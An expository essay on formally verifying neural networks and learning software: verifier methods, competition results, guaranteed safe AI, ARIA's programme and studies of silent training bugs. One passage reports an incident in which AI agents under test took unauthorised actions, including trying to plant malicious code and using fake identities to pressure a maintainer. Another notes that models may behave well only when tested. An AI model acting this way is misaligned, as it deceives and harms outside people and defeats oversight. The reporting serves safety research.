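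Interval propagation can give bounds too loose to prove a true property, but splitting the input region can tighten them enough. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, so its output is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each term between 0 and 1 but doesn't track that both come from the same x, so its bounds on the difference are [−1, 1]. These can't prove a specification that requires the output to stay below 0.3. If a verifier splits the region into quarters and treats each one separately, each term varies by only 0.25 within a quarter. The bounds on the difference are then [−0.25, 0.25] in every quarter, and the four results together prove the property.

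The looseness builds up in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter limits with intervals inside several networks, the limits on the output moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason but work well in practice.

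A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of the input instead of by two fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so CROWN computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) exactly, as x − x = 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0, so CROWN bounds it above by (x + 1)/2 and below by λx, for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½. By symmetry it is at least −½, so the limits are half as wide as the interval method's. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

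Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by treating the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. When x ≥ 0 both terms equal x, and when x < 0 both equal 0, so the difference is always exactly 0. For a ReLU network, such splitting always reaches an answer eventually if rounding is ignored. But each neuron whose input can fall on either side of 0 may double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

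Exact verification is NP-hard, so no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. A method that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such term per clause, so the sum is 0 exactly when every clause is true. A second output can rule out inputs between 0 and 1 by adding up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, since this term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The clauses can then all be satisfied exactly when both outputs can be 0 at once.

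NP-hardness is about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers correctly answered all 100 test problems built in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each. Even so, checking neural networks in general is harder than checking a perceptron. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but showing that none exists may take exponentially long.

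### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard success story is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built a version that chooses its advice using 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

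The paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, set out ten properties for these networks in 2017. They include the following:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.
- If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

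The paper specifies each of these properties precisely with ranges for the five inputs. In the second property, for example, "directly ahead" means within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the aircraft's own heading, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Engineers can write such properties because every input has a physical meaning. The properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, whereas local robustness covers only inputs near one recorded example.

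The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the network broke its specification in about a quarter of the cases. A test on random encounters might have missed some of these failures. The results cover single advisories and don't establish whether a series of them keeps two aircraft apart.

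### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers had built it in only two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

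These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

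Network size doesn't determine how hard a question is. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they use the same kind of architecture as language models, with more varied operations that are harder to bound. This benchmark also excludes questions that a simple method could answer, so the 123 proofs are weak evidence of the success rate on ordinary images.

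VGG-16 was already a competition benchmark in 2022, so the competition's largest network hasn't grown in four years. Moonshot AI's 2025 language model, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Memory is one obstacle, because standard verifiers must fit their matrices on a single graphics processor. In a test with about a billion weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory by dividing the work between two processors. But the test measured memory use on a network with a single hidden layer, so it isn't evidence that anyone can verify a useful model of that size.

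Work on language has so far used smaller targets. In the sentence-filter benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One filter deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, the other with medical queries. The property to prove is that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around rewordings and misspellings of a sentence. A counterexample is a point in this box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. The proofs cover the filter but not the language model that supplies its numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on pretrained language models themselves, at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both from 2019. Its certificates extend findings about a model's inner workings from a single input to a neighbourhood of inputs, but they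 do not prove that the model's answers are safe.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by including interval bounds in the loss during training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that such networks generally do far worse on ordinary inputs. Conventional networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 to each pixel value, which classified 57% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The verifier could prove local robustness for 35%. Even with six networks trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. Those failures alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

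These proofs also depend on the tool being correct. Murphy and colleagues proved their checker correct, but most neural-network verifiers are large unverified programs, and rounding errors can cause them to give wrong answers. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. A false claim of proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. For instance, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and nobody refuted any of them. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check,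 which would make them more like the hybrid perceptron.

### One proof for each set of weights

People who would rather verify learning code can reply that all these guarantees lapse when a network is retrained, whereas a theorem like Certigrad's still applies. A developer who retrains, even on the same data, has to run the verifier again and may get a different answer.

Networks trained with the same code can differ greatly in how often a verifier can prove them robust. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each network, with ε = 0.007 and a limit of five minutes per image. The verifier proved local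 robustness for an average of 54 images per network, with a standard deviation of 29, and the best and worst networks were 83 images apart. Some of this variation may come from proofs that the verifier couldn't finish in time rather than from real weaknesses in the networks.

This experiment supports the reply, since a proof about one network was a poor guide to the next. It is also a problem for the code-first side. All ten networks came from the same code, so a theorem about that code would have applied to all of them, and a developer couldn't have used it to choose one. Only checks on the individual networks revealed the difference.

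Picking the network with the most proofs is also only a partial answer. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and found that networks that did well on one half also did well on the other for digits, but the correlation was weak for photographs of frost on Mars. Each proof covers only inputs close to one image, so an image that arrives after deployment needs its own proof.

Repeating the proofs takes computing time rather than human effort. At up to five minutes per image, 100 images take at most eight hours and twenty minutes, which is practical for a small network that changes a few times a year. If a system keeps learning while people use it, its weights may change again before the verifier finishes.

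The code-first side has a stronger point about diagnosis. A counterexample shows that the model is wrong, but not whether the data, the training method or an implementation error is responsible. A proof about the model can also succeed while the training code still contains an error. If a wrong gradient makes training slower or the model less accurate without making it less robust, the model will pass a robustness check, and the error will affect the next model the developer trains.

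## The case for directing proof effort elsewhere

Both sides of that exchange agree that machine learning is a good place to use formal proof, but disagree about whether to start with the code or the model. Other researchers question the shared assumption. Some think proofs miss most of what goes wrong in learning systems. Others want more proofs, but about conventional software or an AI system's effects on the world.

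### Failures without a coding error

A learning system can cause harm even if its code does what the designers intended. If the training examples leave out an important situation, or the loss rewards something people didn't want, correct code can train a model with the same flaw. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that learn from rewards based on human feedback. Such a system could earn a high reward either by doing what people want or by taking control of the mechanism that issues the rewards. A proof that the gradients are correct doesn't rule out the second outcome, because both behaviors raise the reward.

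Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing AI agents. These models, which act on their own over many steps, had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

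According to AISI, the agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Mistakes in the set-up contributed, since some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But it also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

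All of this could have happened without an implementation error in the code that trained the model. Such an error could have contributed, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so a bug at one company is an unlikely explanation.

### Graceful degradation as a reason not to bother

Aiken treated the graceful degradation of learning systems as a reason for proof, but a sceptic can use it to argue against proof. If an error barely changes the results, there is little benefit in removing it, and doing so through proof takes a lot of work.

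A small example shows when each of them is right. Suppose a program estimates a number w by minimising the loss

1 + ½(w − 3)²,

where the 1 comes from label noise. The best value of w is 3, and the correct gradient is w − 3. A bug adds 0.3 to the gradient, so training settles at w = 2.7. The loss there is 1.045 instead of 1, which a developer could easily put down to noise, but w is 10% too low. The loss is nearly flat around its lowest point and rises only with the square of the error in w, so it conceals small errors well.

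The sceptic is right that the bug hardly matters if w is one of many weights in a program that recommends films. But if w is the estimated effect of a drug, and doctors use it to set doses, the bug matters a great deal even though the loss looks fine. Graceful degradation is therefore a reason for proof only when people depend on something more sensitive to bugs than the loss or accuracy that developers watch. How often real bugs are of this harmful kind is an empirical question.

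### How to specify a car

Another objection is that nobody can write down what a learning system should do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out this problem in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first published in 2016). They describe verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ, and checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. With conventional software, engineers usually know S exactly, because it is a program or a circuit, and can describe E loosely. With a learning system, all three inputs are hard to supply.

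A complete specification for a program that recognises cars in photographs would be a mathematical condition on the pixels that is true of every image with a car in it and false of all others. People use machine learning for this task because they don't know how to write such a condition. If someone did write one in a form that a computer could evaluate efficiently, it would already be a car recogniser, and there would be little reason to train another.

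This objection limits what people can prove about trained models, but not what they can prove about learning code, since the derivative of softplus has a one-line specification whatever the network is for. For trained models, local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled as a car, and the collision-avoidance properties avoid it by referring to physical measurements instead of pixels. Neither approach yields a proof that a program recognises cars in general.

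Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need to specify the recogniser if they can specify the whole vehicle. For example, engineers could require the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. They can state this property without referring to cars or pixels.

### Modelling the street

A specification for the whole vehicle is easier to write but harder to prove, because the proof needs a description of everything the vehicle might meet. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. Verifiers of conventional software often over-approximate an uncertain environment, allowing for more behaviour than can really occur so that the proof covers whatever does. Seshia and colleagues expect that in traffic this would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

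A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If the environment model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead at any moment, a controller can guarantee to avoid the pedestrian only by keeping the car below about 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) near parked vans. If the model instead assumes that nobody steps out less than 15 metres ahead, the proof succeeds at 14 metres per second, but it doesn't cover a child who runs out within those 15 metres.

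Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify the assumptions a proof depends on and build the car to check them while it drives. They report that their preliminary work did this in simple cases. Such checks help only if the car still has time to react after an assumption fails. If a proof depends on the road being dry, the car can slow down when its sensors detect rain. But when the child appears 5 metres ahead, the check comes too late for the car to stop.

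### Verifying the ordinary software around models

These difficulties are much smaller for a lot of conventional software. A file-compression program has an obvious specification: compressing a file and then decompressing it must return exactly the original. The only environment to specify is the input, which can be any file. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove this property.

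Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. She argues for verifying critical software mainly as a defence against attackers. AI models can now find security flaws that experts missed for decades, including one that survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to install each repair without disrupting old systems that need to keep running, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

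There is good evidence that formal verification works on real systems. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Ammann notes that expert red teams assigned to attack the software could not break it.

The tolerance objection doesn't apply to security software either. A single invalid memory access can give an attacker control of a whole machine, so removing one small error can be very valuable. Ammann's list of possible targets includes operating systems, browsers and the infrastructure for training, testing and running AI models. She therefore agrees with the code-first side that some machine-learning software deserves proofs, but she wants to prove that attackers can't break in, whereas Certigrad's theorem is about correct gradients.

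Verified software might also limit the damage when a model misbehaves. AISI observes that in several of the July cases, the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It is now building finer controls on internet access. A verified firewall could guarantee that an agent connects only to permitted addresses, but someone would still have to choose those addresses, and in July the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

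Some people who like formal verification think its supporters expect too much from it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for working on AI safety. He also thinks developing such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Guaranteed safe AI

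Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later inputs being similar to the tested ones. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

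They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a laboratory service that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the safety specification would require the service to reject sequences someone could use to produce pathogens or poisons. Before making a sequence, the system would have to verify that the risk of harmful use was below a conservative bound. The world model allows the specification to refer to what happens to people afterwards, instead of only listing which orders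 to accept.

A world model might be a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, a set of probabilistic models that experts have audited, or a description formally derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is the over-approximation that caused trouble for the car. Requiring the proof to cover a large set may rule out useful behaviour by the system, but a small set may omit what someone actually does.

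They also show how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the probability that the system really meets its specification is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this lower limit on the probability of safety is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million, and a car that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in less than 17 minutes. The true probability of safety may be much higher than the limit. But the value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from a proof.

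### Whether anyone can build the world model

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Critics point out that a formal proof is about symbols, and that existing proofs in engineering don't extend to physical outcomes. For example, engineers used an automatic tool to rule out design errors in the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but that result didn't cover a defective transistor or a torn parachute.

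The gap is far larger for DNA. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires knowledge of human biology that nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even if we knew the laws perfectly, a simulation would need a starting state. In 2024 researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that level of detail, a whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes, and the map doesn't record everything a simulation would need.

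Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model will yield a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is true if the modellers estimate the uncertainty correctly, but the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. However, a planner needs to predict only how one plan will go and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People also may not be able to inspect the planner's model of the world.

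They reply, finally, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build world models, even rough ones. They also cite the history of bridges to show what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Critics answer that structural engineers rely on estimates and safety margins, not on proofs that a bridge will stand. The history of bridges is therefore better evidence for modelling than for formal proof.

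A narrower specification can avoid much of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof is mostly about comparing strings of letters, which is ordinary software verification, but it gives no protection against a harmful sequence that isn't on the list.

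Even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a customer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. The real machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose building systems from simple components, each with its own proof and a guarantee that it will reveal tampering. Critics expect such guarantees to need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

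### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to test the approach in practice. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's safety.

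The programme has since changed course. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for it. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million for the machine-learning work went instead to open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models, specifications and proofs. She adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

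ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, but let projects from the first round finish. Cybersecurity became the first priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million of a total budget of £59 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

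ARIA has moved its main demonstrations to software security, where even most critics of guaranteed safe AI expect proofs to work. Its reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the move isn't evidence that world models have failed. But it delays a large test of the disputed claim that people can prove useful things about physical and social outcomes.

Research on that claim continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work on certifying AI agents in the world and on a logic for verified machine learning. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann still hopes to extend verification to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. She accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place more of their trust in the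 specifications and assumptions. She also sees an open problem in how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system in front of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another round of funding for applications before then.

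## Do errors in learning software stay hidden, and do tests find them?

The case for verifying learning code depends on the claim that errors survive in everyday practice because nobody notices them. When Selsam and colleagues argued this in 2017, their example from widely used software was the unexplained failure in Theano. Since then, researchers have collected hundreds of confirmed bugs, and a few companies have described their own. These records help show how many errors are silent, how much damage they do, and whether good tests would catch them.

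### How many bugs are silent

Silent errors, which give wrong results without a crash, were a minority in two studies of fixed bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 123 fixed bugs in one part of the compiler that translates models into faster code in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Of these bugs, 88 caused a crash, 7 made the program run out of time, and 28 gave a different result from the uncompiled program. Wen and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks gave incorrect results without a crash.

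But both counts come from bug reports, and people report only the bugs they notice. Researchers who look for wrong results find a larger share of silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* presents TransFuzz, a tool that takes an old bug report and tests whether functions with a similar purpose have the same fault. In PyTorch it found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes.

| Where the bugs came from | Bugs | Silent | Share |
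|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bugs in four frameworks, as cited by Wen and colleagues | 1,000 | 243 | 24% |
| Fixed PyTorch compiler bugs, from Yuan and colleagues | 123 | 28 | 23% |
| PyTorch bugs that TransFuzz found | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| Problems that Amazon's Plumbline found | 61 | 32 | 52% |

TransFuzz and Plumbline deliberately look for silent errors, so they probably overstate the share of bugs that are silent, just as bug reports probably understate it. TransFuzz also counts slow performance and misleading messages as silent bugs, and these needn't affect a trained model. But 74% of the silent bugs it found had been in PyTorch for more than three years, so heavy use of a library doesn't reliably expose them.

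### Checking new models at Amazon

Plumbline provides the most detailed evidence about current training software. Engineers at Amazon use it to check that a training framework handles a newly released model correctly before anyone starts a long run. In September and October 2026 they applied it to five language models in three frameworks and found the 61 problems. Each check compares one part of the process with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the official model files or a separate calculation.

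The step check tests gradients. It takes the first few layers of the model and trains them for one step in the framework. It also runs the same examples through the model's own released implementation, at higher precision and on an ordinary processor. For each group of parameters, such as those of the attention layers, it then compares the framework's gradient g with the reference gradient:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

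Even correct gradients differ slightly, because the programs round numbers and may add them in a different order. Plumbline therefore measures two noise floors. F₁ is the value of s between two identical runs of the framework, and F₂ is its value between a low-precision and a high-precision run of the reference. A group of parameters fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

Suppose the two floors are 0.2% and 0.5%, so that the limit is 2%. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the five models, some weights received eight times their correct gradient because the program summed the values from eight graphics processors (GPUs) when each already held the total. For those weights alone, s = |8g − g|/|g| = 7, which is 350 times the limit. But the check pools all the weights in a group, so the group would pass if the affected weights made up less than about 0.3% of the size of its gradient. A check with this much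 tolerance could also miss a 2% error like the one Grosse and Duvenaud planted and caught with an exact test.

Wen and colleagues report that s was at most 3.44 times the larger floor in steps with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the floor in steps that had a known defect and failed the check. The second figure excludes any defect that passed, so it doesn't measure how many defects the check misses.

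The comparisons with references, including the step check, were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed Plumbline's convergence checks, which test whether a whole run follows its recipe and trains stably. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the program omitted the token (unit of text) that ends a reply from the loss, so the model didn't learn when to stop. The loss fell as usual because the model was still learning from the rest of each conversation.

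Another error came from rounding. A training run stored its weights in a 16-bit format and used a learning rate of 0.000005, which is roughly the size of each change to a weight. In this format, the numbers nearest to 0.02 are about 0.00012 away, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 gives 0.02 again. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not, but the loss looked normal. A theorem about real numbers, like Certigrad's, could not rule out this error.

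Some of the silent problems would have been easy to see. When one framework loaded the model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the network's 32 experts, the sub-networks that divide up a layer's computation. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Giving equal probability to 200,000 possible tokens would have produced a lower loss, about 12.2. The damaged model passed the convergence checks only because they don't test the value of the loss. An engineer who knew roughly what loss to expect would have noticed the error at once.

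The 61 problems also come from an unusually error-prone period, when frameworks had only just added support for new models. More than a year later, the same code might contain fewer errors. Nobody knows how many problems Plumbline missed.

### A healthy loss and a broken model

Nobody ran such a check on BLOOM-176B, a large language model whose training contained an error. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. The software split most layers across GPUs because they were too big for one, but several GPUs kept full copies of certain small layers. These copies should always have been identical. Because of a bug, the training library DeepSpeed applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, only to the copy on the first GPU, and the copies drifted apart.

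The program didn't crash, and neither the loss nor the accuracy looked abnormal. The developers discovered the error after ten days, while investigating a different one. They spent another nine days merging the copies and limiting the damage.

To measure the bug's effect, Jiang and colleagues reproduced it in a small language model, merged the copies, and compared the result with a correctly trained model. After 2,000 steps the faulty model's loss was 1.1% higher on validation data and 2.7% higher on test data. After 4,000 steps the differences had grown to 3.1% and 4.7%. This is one of the few direct measurements of the harm from a real silent error, but it comes from a single small model and can't show how much the bug would have harmed BLOOM itself.

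They also built TrainCheck, which checks a training run against rules that should hold at every step. For example, copies of the same layer should stay equal, and the optimizer should change the parameters. TrainCheck infers these rules, and the conditions under which each applies, from runs of programs that people already trust.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It detected 18, each within one training step of the error taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients found only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another that saved some of the weights incorrectly, because it doesn't track the variables involved. It also helped to find six previously unknown bugs.

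This comparison supports half of the argument for proof, namely that the numbers developers usually watch are bad at revealing errors, as Aiken and Selsam's group supposed. *TTrace* (2025) gives another example, in which the loss and gradient size of a faulty program stayed close to those of a correct one for many steps. But lightweight tests that check the computation's internals found most of the errors in Jiang and colleagues' sample. That sample contains only errors that somebody had already noticed and that the researchers could reproduce, so TrainCheck may find a smaller share of undiscovered errors.

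### Three bugs in a running service

Errors can also enter the software that runs a model after training. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why many users had been getting worse answers from Claude:

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August a routine change to the distribution of traffic made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, after 30 days.
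- From 25 August to 2 September, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- On 26 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most probable next token. Engineers withdrew the code after nine days for one model and after 17 days for another.

A workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and removed it in August because they believed they had found and fixed the cause. A deeper bug remained in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some combinations of settings it returned completely wrong results, and the same request could succeed once and fail the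 next time.

Users complained about the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", which is the graceful degradation Aiken described, in a system with millions of users. The company also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, that privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations, and that the three overlapping bugs produced confusing reports.

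A proof about gradients would not have prevented any of these bugs. The first was in ordinary software that routes traffic, the second was a configuration mistake, and the third was in a compiler, which Certigrad's theorem assumes is correct. But a very short specification would have ruled out the third: the most probable token must always be among those the method returns. Engineers could have tested this property or tried to prove it. They exposed the bug by comparing the method's output with a reference, the correct output of the same code on an ordinary processor.

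Something similar happened in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A change on 26 March was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). Anthropic reports that the change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as unit tests. The bug was in conventional software, but users experienced it as a worse model.

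### Compiler bugs that automatic testers missed

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines compiler bugs more systematically. It narrows 2,542 reports from April 2023 to April 2025 down to 116 confirmed correctness bugs, in which a compiled model gives wrong outputs without any error message. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from converging in training.

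The researchers could reproduce the fault and identify the repair for 77 of the bugs. They ran five automatic testing tools on the affected versions of PyTorch and counted a bug as found if a tool produced a test that failed before the repair and passed after it. Together the tools found 26 of the 77 bugs (33.8%), and the best two found 12 each.

One of the bugs they describe shows how a reasonable test can miss an error. A model kept a counter and returned the next number from a list each time it ran, so six runs should have given 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled model gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler had reused an outdated translation in which the counter no longer moved. Most of the tools run a compiled model once and compare its output with the uncompiled model's. Both outputs would be 2, so the test would pass.

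The tools found none of the 15 bugs in the part of the compiler that captures the structure of a model. Four of these needed a special test, such as repeated runs, and most of the others involved features of Python or PyTorch that the tools rarely use. The tools also missed 13 bugs in individual operations that at least one tool had tested, because they never tried the unusual inputs, such as extreme values, that trigger the bugs.

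These misses are good evidence for using proof, which covers extreme values and repeated runs without anyone having to think of them. They're also evidence for better tests. AlignGuard, a tool from Li and colleagues, uses a language model to modify existing tests so that they resemble the 116 known bugs. It found 23 new correctness bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed them all and gave 14 high priority. Yuan and colleagues used a similar approach on the part of the compiler they studied and found 23 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 15.

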